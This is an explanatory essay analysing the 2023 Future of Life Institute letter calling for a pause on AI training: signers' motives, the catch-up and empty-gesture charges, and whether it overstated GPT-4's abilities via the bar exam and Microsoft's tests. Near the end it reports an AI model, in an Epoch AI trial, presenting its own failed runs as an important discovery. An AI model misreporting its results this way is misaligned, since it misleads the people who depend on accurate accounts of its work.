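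Altman's claim that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 calls for some caution. He was under pressure over safety, and the claim made the letter look pointless. OpenAI could also have trained a model stronger than GPT-4 under another name. At MIT, Altman said that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues of their own. Later events mostly support him, though. OpenAI announced in May 2024 that it had recently begun training its next frontier model, which would put the start about 13 months after the letter. In between, it released improved versions of GPT-4 without saying how much computing went into them, so someone who judged power by test scores might have counted one of them as a breach of the pause.

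A pause would not have started on the day the letter appeared, because governments would have needed months to impose a moratorium. The later it began, the closer it would have come to OpenAI's next training run. A six-month moratorium starting in February 2024 would have delayed a run starting in May by about three months.

Altman's statement weakens the claim that a pause in 2023 would have let rivals catch up, but it is little evidence of why anyone signed. Signatories in March could not see OpenAI's schedule, and many probably assumed, as the drafters did, that GPT-5 was under way. Some could therefore have signed to slow OpenAI down, even if a pause would not have let rivals catch up.

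### Which other laboratories the limit would have bound

On the compute estimates that FLI relied on, Spinellis was right that only OpenAI had reached GPT-4's level when the letter came out. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year at OpenAI working on safety, also thought the letter was presumably aimed at OpenAI more than anyone else. Speaking for himself in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, he said that some people inside the company had argued for slowing down.

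But Google was close to training a model that the pause would have covered. In May 2023 it said that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it announced the largest version, Gemini Ultra, reporting better scores than GPT-4's on most of the standard tests it listed. Some of that training very probably fell within the six months after the letter. If so, a pause from the end of March would have forced Google to stop partway or settle for a smaller model, while OpenAI, by its own account, had no such training run to stop. Google, which had the most obvious interest in catching up, might therefore have lost more from a pause than OpenAI.

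Gemini also gives a rough value for L. Google announced a model that beat GPT-4 about nine months after GPT-4's release. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training adds more than six months, because OpenAI waited that long to release the finished model. Twelve months is a reasonable middle figure.

Google's conduct in March 2023 does not suggest that it wanted a pause. It did not answer Wired's request for comment, and the Center for Data Innovation, an industry group that Google helps to fund, opposed the letter. ITIF's *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023) quotes the group warning against the US "hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage". Google is one of several backers, so the group may not have spoken for it.

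The Google and DeepMind employees whom Parr listed signed as individuals. The three from DeepMind on FLI's list were research scientists who could not commit the company to anything. Wired also found names from Microsoft on the list. Microsoft was OpenAI's main partner, so if the letter was meant to help OpenAI's rivals catch up, those employees were asking for something that would hurt their own employer.

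### Signers with something to gain

Three of the best-known signers ran companies that developed AI.

Musk had the clearest conflict of interest. He and the head of his family office incorporated X.AI in Nevada in March 2023, the month of the letter. He also ran Tesla, which develops driving software and robots. Pringle (2023), in *'It won't solve the challenges'*, noted that it was unclear whether Tesla would pause its own AI work or whether the letter's limit covered it. Tesla's software was a different kind of product from GPT-4, so Tesla could almost certainly have continued that work.

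Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which helped to create the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) pointed out on 29 March that Stable Diffusion competed with OpenAI's DALL-E. But image generators took far less computing to train than GPT-4, so they fell below the letter's limit, and OpenAI could have kept improving DALL-E during the pause. Mostaque would therefore have gained little in that market. In language models, Stability was so far behind that six months would hardly have mattered. He told Wired that he supported the pause because it was "time to put commercial priorities to the side", though saying so doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

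Connor Leahy's company, Conjecture, was a small London start-up working on AI safety. It didn't have the money or chips to build a model close to GPT-4, even with a pause.

These interests also conflicted. Craig Peters, the head of Getty Images, signed the letter alongside Mostaque while Getty was suing Mostaque's company, Stability AI, for copying its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. The two seem unlikely to have shared a commercial plan.

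Most of the prominent signers had no AI company to protect. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2023 copy of the letter, about 65 of the roughly 110 names are current or retired professors, including a specialist in molecular evolution and several physicists. FLI chose which names to print, though, and the full list has a rather different makeup. FLI's FAQ lists over 1,800 chief executives, compared with 1,500 professors, but FLI didn't say how many of the executives ran AI companies or how large their companies were. Even PC Gamer's *Tech luminaries including Musk and Wozniak beg AI pioneers*, which briefly raised the cynical explanation, added that plenty of signers had nothing obvious to gain.

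Academics can also have an interest in a pause. Aaronson had been puzzled by the choice of six months until a friend in academic AI explained why he had signed. The friend and his colleagues had written papers on the safety of ChatGPT, which went out of date when GPT-4 appeared a few months later. They were now writing about GPT-4 and did not want those papers to go out of date too. Aaronson joked that six months might not save civilisation but was just enough for "getting papers into academic AI conferences". Spinellis, more harshly, found it "a bit rich" for privileged knowledge workers to worry about automation now that it threatened their own jobs, after decades in which it had taken other people's.

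Neither remark has much to do with OpenAI's rivals. Aaronson's friend wanted the technology to stop changing long enough to study it, which is close to what the letter asked for, and he would have complained about any company that moved that fast. His case also shows that having a stake in a pause proves little, since almost everyone who follows AI closely stands to gain or lose something from one, including Hoffman and Aaronson, who criticised it.

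The weak version of the charge, that some signatories had thought about slowing down a competitor, is nearly impossible to refute. With tens of thousands of signatures, it would be surprising if nobody had. Because this is likely with so many signatures, it reveals little about the letter, whose wording was settled before most signatories had seen it.

The strong version of the charge requires the drafters to have had this motive, and the evidence for that is thin. FLI says it takes no money from companies trying to build human-level AI and wrote the letter without Musk. The most awkward fact for FLI is that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded it and signed the letter, led the first large investment round in Anthropic in 2021. Former OpenAI employees had started Anthropic, and it released its own chatbot, Claude, in the same month as the letter. Tallinn's stake in a direct rival of OpenAI makes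 him a better suspect than Mostaque or Leahy. But he had helped found a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012, years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and his long-standing worry about AI is a sufficient reason for him to sign.

### FLI's answer on catching up

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute addressed whether a pause would let other countries catch up. It answered that nobody "wins" by developing a system that is powerful and possibly uncontrollable, and that in any case "a six-month pause is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". It did not address the same question about companies, although Spinellis had raised it the day before.

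The answer that six months was too short to catch up is in one way stronger for companies than for countries. A Chinese laboratory outside the agreement could have trained models more powerful than GPT-4 while the American ones waited, but a company inside it would have had to stop at GPT-4's level. If six months was too short for a rival that ignored the limit, it was certainly too short for one equally far behind that obeyed it.

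But the companies were not equally far behind. FLI's answer holds up well for any laboratory two years behind, but is much weaker for Google. It also treats catching up as all or nothing. A company that cuts a rival's lead from 12 months to 6 has not caught up, but it has gained something very valuable. If OpenAI had been ready to start its next training run when the letter came out, a six-month pause would have given its followers that gain.

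FLI's first answer is more relevant, but it only persuades people who already share FLI's view of the danger. If the next generation of models might be uncontrollable, a company loses little by giving up its lead in building them. Someone who expects GPT-5 to be a profitable product without that danger will see a pause as a transfer of market share to OpenAI's rivals. Much of the disagreement over the catch-up reading comes from this difference, and examining the signers' business interests cannot settle it.

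FLI's reply also depends on the pause ending after six months, which was only the minimum. If the limit had lasted 18 months while governments worked on the rules FLI wanted, a company 12 months behind OpenAI could have reached GPT-4's level in that time. OpenAI would then have lost its whole lead, even if it had planned no new training run for the first six months.

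## What the signers say they meant, and the charge of an empty gesture

The organisers have explained the letter several times since March 2023, as have a few dozen signers, and most of them say they did not expect a pause. Some critics concluded that the letter was an empty gesture that let people go on record as worried without giving anything up. The organisers say they were trying to free the laboratories from a race and make governments act, and that the letter could do some of this even if nobody paused.

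### How a joint pause could end a race

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) suspected that the laboratories wanted a pause but feared their competitors, and it argued in its FAQ that a public commitment by all the laboratories would relieve the pressure. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that FLI's president, Max Tegmark, blamed "Moloch" in a podcast interview about a month after signing. Moloch is a monster in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and some writers on AI use the name for competition that pushes everybody towards a result nobody chose.

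In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn said that people inside the rival companies already talked about the need to coordinate but always left out "when". The letter's line "That point is now" supplied the missing date. Tallinn's investments in AI laboratories make him an obvious suspect for anyone who thinks the signers wanted time to catch up, but he said he had made them "not to make money, but to have some kind of influence".

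Whether a public commitment would have been enough depends on what each laboratory wanted most. Suppose two laboratories each decide whether to pause or keep training, and score the four possible outcomes. The scores are invented, and only their order matters.

| Outcome for the laboratory | Score if it mainly fears falling behind | Score if it mainly wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
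| It trains while the other pauses | 2 | 4 |
| Both train | 1 | 1 |
| It pauses while the other trains | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of laboratory would rather pause together than race. The fearful one trains only because it expects its rival to train. If it trusts its rival's promise to pause, it will pause too, because that earns it 3 points and training would earn it 2. The ambitious one does best by training while its rival pauses, so it will break a promise to pause, and its rival can expect this. Two ambitious laboratories therefore race even though both would be better off pausing, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. To make them pause, someone outside has to penalize training by more than one point in this example.

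FLI's FAQ had described the laboratories as fearful, but six months later Tegmark described them as ambitious. In an interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he compared the companies to drivers speeding through fog towards a cliff, with a lot of money just past the edge. He said many of them thought the technology would give them enough power to turn round and stop everyone behind them. A company that believes this will not pause because the others promise to. The drafters had allowed for the problem by asking for a verifiable pause and, failing that, a government moratorium. By March 2024 FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, no longer believed the voluntary part would work. He wrote that the companies had shown their main commitment was to speed and competitive advantage, and that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside".

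Leading AI developers now describe the race much as FLI did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among them that progress may soon need to slow, but that no lab can realistically slow down alone.

### What the organisers expected

FLI's statements about its expectations are somewhat at odds. Two days after the letter became public, FLI wrote in its FAQ that its "central hope" was for the racing companies to pause and coordinate. In September, Tegmark told Albergotti, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause." FLI could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and "immediate" leaves room for a later pause, which Tegmark still wanted. He argued that governments should make AI companies prove their products safe, as drug companies must, and that some of the work would then have to stop until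 the companies could do so. But the letter called on laboratories to stop "immediately", and its readers in March could not have known that FLI's president did not expect them to.

Tegmark said his main goal had been to make worry about AI respectable. He said many people had been anxious but kept quiet for fear of looking like scaremongers who hated technology. He wanted them to "feel safe having the conversation".

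The FAQ is evidence that he did not invent this goal after the pause had failed. It already said that the letter could "help channel the political will" for rules that would take longer than six months to write. As an example, it said that UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, had used the letter to press its member states to move faster on AI ethics.

One person who had watched the letter come together described the goal more exactly in a comment on a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. The commenter had hoped to create "common knowledge" that many people were afraid of whatever came after GPT-4. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A thousand researchers can each worry privately and think they are alone, and a published list of names corrects this even if no laboratory pauses.

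Mowshowitz supported the letter and valued the pause "almost entirely for its symbolic value" and as groundwork for later agreements. He expected it to have very little effect on the pace of progress. He compared the pause to the safety tests that ARC, an outside research group, had run on GPT-4. He thought those tests could not have caught a truly dangerous model but were practice for tests that might one day have to.

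It is hard to say how much the letter achieved by these standards. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) says it "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That is too generous, since the drafters themselves cited OpenAI's statements about risk. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) makes the more modest claim that the letter helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Tegmark cited a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but he gave no earlier figure to compare it with. Aguirre listed government actions up to March 2024, including a US order that developers share safety test results and a declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit, but he did not claim that the letter had caused any of them.

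Aguirre had told Axios that the British summit was now the best hope for "slowing down" AI, which Axios called a subtle reframing of his original goal. The FAQ suggests that FLI had sought both a pause and political will from the first week, which would weaken a possible criticism that it changed its goal after failing to get a pause. However, FLI put the pause in the letter's title and the political will in an answer near the bottom of a web page.

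### The study of signers' reasons

The organisers could speak only for themselves, but in spring 2023 Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked signers directly about the letter for a course paper. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 of them interviews and the rest written answers. The interviewees included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and heads of companies, on five continents.

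Almost none had signed with much hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, who ran a small British research firm, doubted that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Several thought a pause was not the right step, and a large majority did not accept the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signer had not read the whole text.

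Others meant what the letter said. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to give everybody "a chance to breathe a bit". James Koppel, who trains software engineers, thought nobody could safely build systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity was reason enough to stop.

All of them objected to the pace of development, and none thought governments could leave AI entirely to the market. Their other worries differed. Most mentioned lost jobs, and several talked about convincing falsehoods, fraud, or people growing attached to chatbots. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that content moderators in poor countries look at disturbing material for low pay and without psychological support. The DAIR statement had made almost the same complaint against the letter Winfield signed.

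Struckman and Kupiec sort the signers' aims by audience. Some signers hoped to help developers who already wanted to slow down. Reiner thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious and believed they had slowed down, though he admitted nobody could know. Perilli thought this was naive, arguing that anyone who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build AGI would not let a group of researchers stand in the way.

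Many signers were thinking of regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," Winfield said. John Edwards, a retired business-school professor, doubted that regulators would, since he thought governments understood technology only as a source of tax. Phillip Isola of MIT was more hopeful about the US government, although he expected it to regulate badly.

The third audience was the public. Baeza-Yates signed despite his objections because the famous names gave the letter a chance of public impact. Joe Kwon, a researcher who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and the proposed rules "even if the moratorium failed". Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market.

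These are the best accounts anyone has collected of why ordinary signers signed, but they have serious limits. The paper was not peer-reviewed, and it describes its sample as exceptionally small and biased. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not contribute, and anyone who had signed for a reason they were ashamed of would probably have been among them. MIT, where Tegmark teaches, is over-represented. The contributors described their own motives and approved the final wording. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when it was already plain that no laboratory would pause, so some signers may have wrongly remembered expecting that outcome. Given these limits, the most believable statements are the unflattering ones, such as admitting to not having read the two-page letter, because signers protecting their reputations would have little reason to volunteer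 them.

The paper is also of almost no use for judging the catch-up reading, because none of the 27 contributors it names ran a prominent rival of OpenAI. The closest was Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice-president, but he had retired in 2021 and had not signed the letter.

### Critics of hype who signed

Some of the signers agreed that the letter was hype. The best known was the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had long argued that large language models were unreliable. On the day the letter came out, he wrote that he had not helped draft it and asked how anyone would know what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Soon afterwards, in *The Open Letter Controversy*, he accepted the criticism that the letter was "hypey". He did not think language models were close to AGI, but he thought they could still "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were releasing unreliable software to enormous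 numbers of people with hardly any rules.

Marcus argues for caution because he thinks the danger comes from systems that fail. His argument does not depend on the companies' claims about their products, and if anything it requires those claims to be false, so it is not criti-hype by Vinsel's definition.

In a later post Marcus wrote that the moratorium had never had a realistic chance and that he signed because people needed to speak up "in a coordinated way". He "held [his] nose" at the passages about AGI. He would have preferred the proposal he had written a month earlier with the Canadian politician Michelle Rempel Garner, for a temporary ban on releasing AI systems widely while research continued. But by the time he saw FLI's text, it was final and perhaps thirty significant people had signed, so he could either join them or argue with them in public. He also saw a rare chance to side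 with people he often disagreed with, such as Musk and Yoshua Bengio, his opponent in a heated 2019 debate. Scott Aaronson also noticed the unlikely mix of signers, and guessed that many of those he knew agreed about little else.

Marcus was bitter that the DAIR authors had attacked the letter instead of looking for common ground. He thought they could hardly want GPT-5 after all they had written about earlier models. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University who contributed to the MIT study, said that hype in poorly reviewed publications and the popular press had for years misled people about what AI could do and left them thinking too little about its potential harm.

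The support of signers like Marcus weakens the claim that people signed the letter because they believed in superhuman machines, but it doesn't answer the charge against the text itself. Newspaper readers saw a warning about nonhuman minds signed by well-known scientists. They could not have known that Marcus had signed despite reservations, and his reputation as a sceptic probably made the warning more convincing.

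### The empty-gesture reading

Josh Bernoff, an author and former technology analyst, made the charge of an empty gesture most thoroughly in *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic*. He did not dispute the danger, but he called the letter a "head-fake", a feint in sport that sends an opponent the wrong way, and predicted that its only effect would be publicity. He wrote that Google, Microsoft and Apple would not pause unilaterally, that investors would not stop funding the busiest area in technology, and that an international agreement would probably take a decade.

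Bernoff then went through the wording line by line. The letter repeatedly said that something should be done without saying who should do it. Advanced AI "should be planned for", and research "should be refocused". The letter called for well-justified confidence in a system's effects, but he asked who would justify it and how. He found the sentences asking laboratories to pause clear enough, and thought the list of governance measures was the most useful part. He also rejected human cloning as a precedent, because cloning had offered little profit and involved few experts, whereas AI had thousands of practitioners and vast sums at stake.

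His forecast was right, but two of his reasons were weak. The drafters had asked for a pause that included all the key actors, so no company would have had to pause alone. He also confused running a model with training one when he asked how to restrain "a thousand curious developers". Anybody can rent a few servers to run a model, but training beyond GPT-4 took so much computing that Zvi Mowshowitz counted at most four organisations able to do it within six months. Getting four companies to agree is still difficult, but it is much easier than policing every programmer.

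Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who had also suspected some signers of wanting to speed up while others slowed down, criticised the moral tone of the call for a pause. City A.M.'s *Linkedin founder slams efforts to rein in AI as ‘anti-humanist’* reports that at CogX, a London technology festival, he complained about the idea that people who backed a pause were "the ones who care about humanity". Speaking to Axios in September 2023, he accused the organisers of "virtue signaling", or expressing a moral view to look good. He said, "It hurts the cause," and thought they had lost credibility with AI developers, whose help they needed.

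At CogX, according to Business Insider, Hoffman accepted that the signers believed they were acting for humanity but called this a mistake. He did not claim that they secretly thought AI was safe. His concession is compatible with his charge that they were mainly seeking applause, since a person can announce a sincere belief for that reason. But the charge needs evidence about their motives, and he gave none.

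### Asking for what you do not expect

The signers in the MIT study and Bernoff agree that a pause was never likely, so the dispute is over whether it is honest to ask for something you do not expect to get. It usually is. Opponents of the death penalty petition governors who will almost certainly refuse, and trade unions submit pay claims they do not expect employers to meet in full. We don't consider them frauds, because they want what they are asking for. A fair test of the letter's signers is whether they would have been glad if every laboratory had agreed to pause.

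Koppel and Reiner would have welcomed the pause. Marcus probably would have too, although he would rather have restricted releases than research. But Perilli told the students that he did not "want OpenAI (or any other company) to stop doing what it's doing", which is hard to reconcile with signing the letter. Baeza-Yates thought the letter made the wrong request. Both men were sincerely worried about AI but signed a demand they did not support. Their statements are better evidence for the empty-gesture reading than anything Hoffman or Bernoff produced.

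Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, gave the students the usual defence. "Obviously you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this," he said, adding that he had weighed it up and found that on average it matched his beliefs. This defence works better for a long text with many demands of equal weight than for this letter, because the pause was the main demand and FLI had set it in bold type. Signers could also have refused. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, two researchers who both thought the letter too weak chose differently. Nate Soares signed because it was a step in the right direction, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted much more than six months, was glad that others were signing but would not do so himself.

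Connor Leahy of Conjecture signed the letter but said he did not agree with everything in it. In a later forum post, he and his co-author Gabe worry about people who want progress towards AGI to stop but think this is infeasible. These people ask for something milder so that others will take them seriously, and they choose their words tactically while avoiding outright lies. By this standard, someone who wants a pause and asks for one is being candid, even if a pause is unlikely, and there is more reason to suspect people who only ever ask for what seems realistic.

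A signature does become less informative when the letter is unlikely to bring about a pause. A signer's expected loss is what they would lose in a pause multiplied by the chance that the letter brings one about, so when that chance is close to zero, even someone with a great deal to lose risks little by signing. The heads of AI companies who signed were in this position, including Musk, who later called the letter futile, and their signatures don't prove that they would have accepted a pause. Signing was difficult for others in different ways. The DeepMind researchers publicly asked their own employer to stop some of its most important work, and Marcus took what he called "an immense amount of pushback", much of it from people who shared his doubts about hype.

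A newer petition avoided the gap between what signers asked for and what they wanted. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build the means of pacing AI development. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". Critics still accused them of virtue signalling, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), and objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could in theory stop itself. That second objection would not have applied to Vardi, Winfield or most of the others who signed in 2023.

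## Did the letter overstate what AI could do?

The hype reading starts from the premise that the drafters exaggerated AI's abilities. They wrote that contemporary systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", a claim about the spring of 2023. They called the laboratories' products "digital minds" that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. They also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". AI's progress since then is relevant to that last question, but it can't make the claim about 2023 accurate.

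### The bar exam

The drafters supported the term "human-competitive" with OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers. In the report, OpenAI said GPT-4 showed "human-level performance on the majority" of the professional and academic exams it was given. The most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many US states take to become lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed at about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, at about the 10th.

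GPT-4's bar exam score is better supported than its percentile. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure probably came from a chart for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, on which a score of 300 falls at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. On a chart for a July exam, GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile.

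July sittings include people repeating the exam, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates nationwide. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), so a score's percentile depends on how many standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) it is above or below the average. On the multiple-choice half of the exam, GPT-4 scored 158, against an average of 143.8 for first-time candidates. Martínez put this at the 79th percentile, which implies a standard deviation of about 17.6 points.

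He then compared GPT-4 only with people who had passed, since those are the people who become lawyers. This lowers the percentile because it removes the weakest candidates. If 62% of first-time candidates score below GPT-4 and 30% fail, then GPT-4 beats (62 − 30)/(100 − 30), or about 46%, of those who pass. The 30% is a round number for illustration, but the result is close to Martínez's own estimates:

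| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(Martínez's abstract gives 48th instead of 45th for the whole exam among those who passed.)

The essays lowered GPT-4's overall result. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted the original researchers' grading of the essays, so even the 298 may be too high. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that those researchers rejected his conclusion.

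Another worry was that the questions had been in GPT-4's training data. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article on language models in legal practice, argues that GPT-4 had potentially been trained on every past bar exam question and its answer, and that OpenAI had not documented a check for this exam. OpenAI's report does describe a check on exams in general. OpenAI found a minority of the questions in the training data, ran each exam again without them, and reported the lower of the two scores. That should include the bar exam, though outside researchers ran that one and the report doesn't mention it separately.

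Tests that OpenAI did not choose support the general picture. *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) covers exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. Each has 120 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 60%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 184 of the 297 exams, and GPT-3.5 passed none. GPT-4 failed every exam in several dental specialties, so its ability was uneven across specialties.

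OpenAI's percentile was probably about 20 to 30 points too high, but the letter's claim did not depend on a percentile that high. A system that scores near the middle of newly qualified lawyers on the bar exam is competitive with people at that exam. Martínez himself called the improvement over GPT-3.5 an impressive leap.

### How the Microsoft researchers tested GPT-4

For the Microsoft paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a team led by Sébastien Bubeck tested an early, text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. The researchers worried that any standard test might have been in GPT-4's training data, so they invented many of their own tasks and judged most of the answers themselves. They described this approach as closer to psychology than to machine learning.

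In the best-known task from "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", Microsoft researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams. The picture was crude but recognisable. To check that GPT-4 had not memorised the code, they deleted the horn and asked GPT-4 to put one back, which it did. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three to support the laptop.

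These examples are good evidence that GPT-4 could do more than repeat its training data, but they don't show how often it failed at similar tasks. The team admitted that its approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. It also reported that GPT-4 got simple sums wrong unless it wrote out the steps, and that it was bad at writing that needed planning ahead. The team still concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests on the same model, because OpenAI released a later version than the one the team had tested.

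The programming test was more rigorous. The team took 100 problems that a practice website had posted after GPT-4's training data ended, and GPT-4 solved them about as often as the site's human users did. Yet in OpenAI's report, GPT-4 ranked below the fifth percentile in programming contests. Both results can be right, since contest entrants are much better programmers than the average user of a practice site. Whether GPT-4 was "human-competitive" at programming or law depended heavily on which humans it was compared with, and the drafters did not specify which they meant.

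### From exams to work

Kapoor and Narayanan objected in 2023 that a good exam result is weak evidence of usefulness at work. Martínez gives some reasons why this is true of law. The bar exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and lawyers do not spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. People also sit the exam without books, while GPT-4 had absorbed so much text in training that it was in effect taking an open-book exam. For a person, passing is a sign of other abilities, such as dealing with a client whose story keeps changing, but nobody had shown that this was true for GPT-4.

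In March 2023 there was no good measure of how well AI did whole pieces of paid work. A later measure, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of steps on a computer) real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The center had no obvious reason to make AI look weak, since its director, Dan Hendrycks, had stood by the letter.

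GPT-4 was more than two years older than the agents in that first test and would almost certainly have done worse. Later models' successes don't show what GPT-4 could do, but their failures suggest what it couldn't. If "general tasks" meant complete jobs of the kind people pay for, the letter's claim was false.

However, many of those projects involved video, 3D models or large files, which GPT-4 could not produce. On exams, moving from the bottom tenth to around the middle of the candidates in one generation is fairly described as "becoming" competitive. The sentence was therefore reasonable for exams and short written or programming tasks, but unsupported for work in general, and the phrase "general tasks" invited that wider interpretation. If hype means a claim without empirical support, the wider claim was hype, though a few words naming the tasks would have corrected it.

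### "Digital minds" that nobody can control

The drafters described the systems as minds that their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. Emily Bender objected to the word "minds", but the rest of the description does not depend on it.

The evidence for the rest was good in 2023. OpenAI's engineers knew how they had trained GPT-4, but they could not tell from its parameters why it gave a particular answer. They could forecast its overall prediction error accurately but not all of its skills, so "nobody can predict" was true of some abilities and an exaggeration about others. Kapoor and Narayanan's point in AI Snake Oil about chatbots leaking confidential details is better evidence about control than anything in the letter, because it means that the makers could not reliably make their chatbots obey.

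The word "minds" is harder to assess. If a mind is anything that can use language and solve unfamiliar problems, the stacking puzzle is some evidence that GPT-4 had a limited one. But most readers probably take the word to imply experiences or wants as well. The drafters offered no evidence of those, and exam results and unicorn drawings could not have provided any. The drafters could have written "systems" without changing their warning about control, so "minds" exposed them to the charge of hype without strengthening their argument.

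### The forecast, as of late 2026

The letter hedged its question about nonhuman minds, asking whether we should develop ones that "might eventually" outsmart us. In 2023 the evidence that they might was mainly the trend in AI's abilities. AI has since become much more capable, and the results that come closest to outsmarting people are in mathematics.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. If it is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to an estimate mathematicians can calculate. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it "working with Claude", the company's AI model. He released the proof as 17 million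 lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step.

The next day the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they explain that they checked four things:

- Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is the right one.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
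- The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent tools.
- Several separate programs accept the proof itself.

Two of these checking programs come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also reported that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used Claude to run his checks. Using Claude doesn't weaken the checks, because the programs accept or reject a proof by fixed rules, whoever starts them.

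By Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the work, starting with an easier case and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion near the end. An expert working with an AI therefore solved a problem that generations of experts had failed to solve without one. This is strong evidence that AI can contribute at the highest level in at least one demanding field, and it makes the claim that AI "might eventually outsmart us" much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

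AI looks less impressive at ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do its jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff graded the models by the standards they apply to colleagues, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision.

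The mistakes were often errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow but still made a cluttered chart.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch AI's index of general ability.

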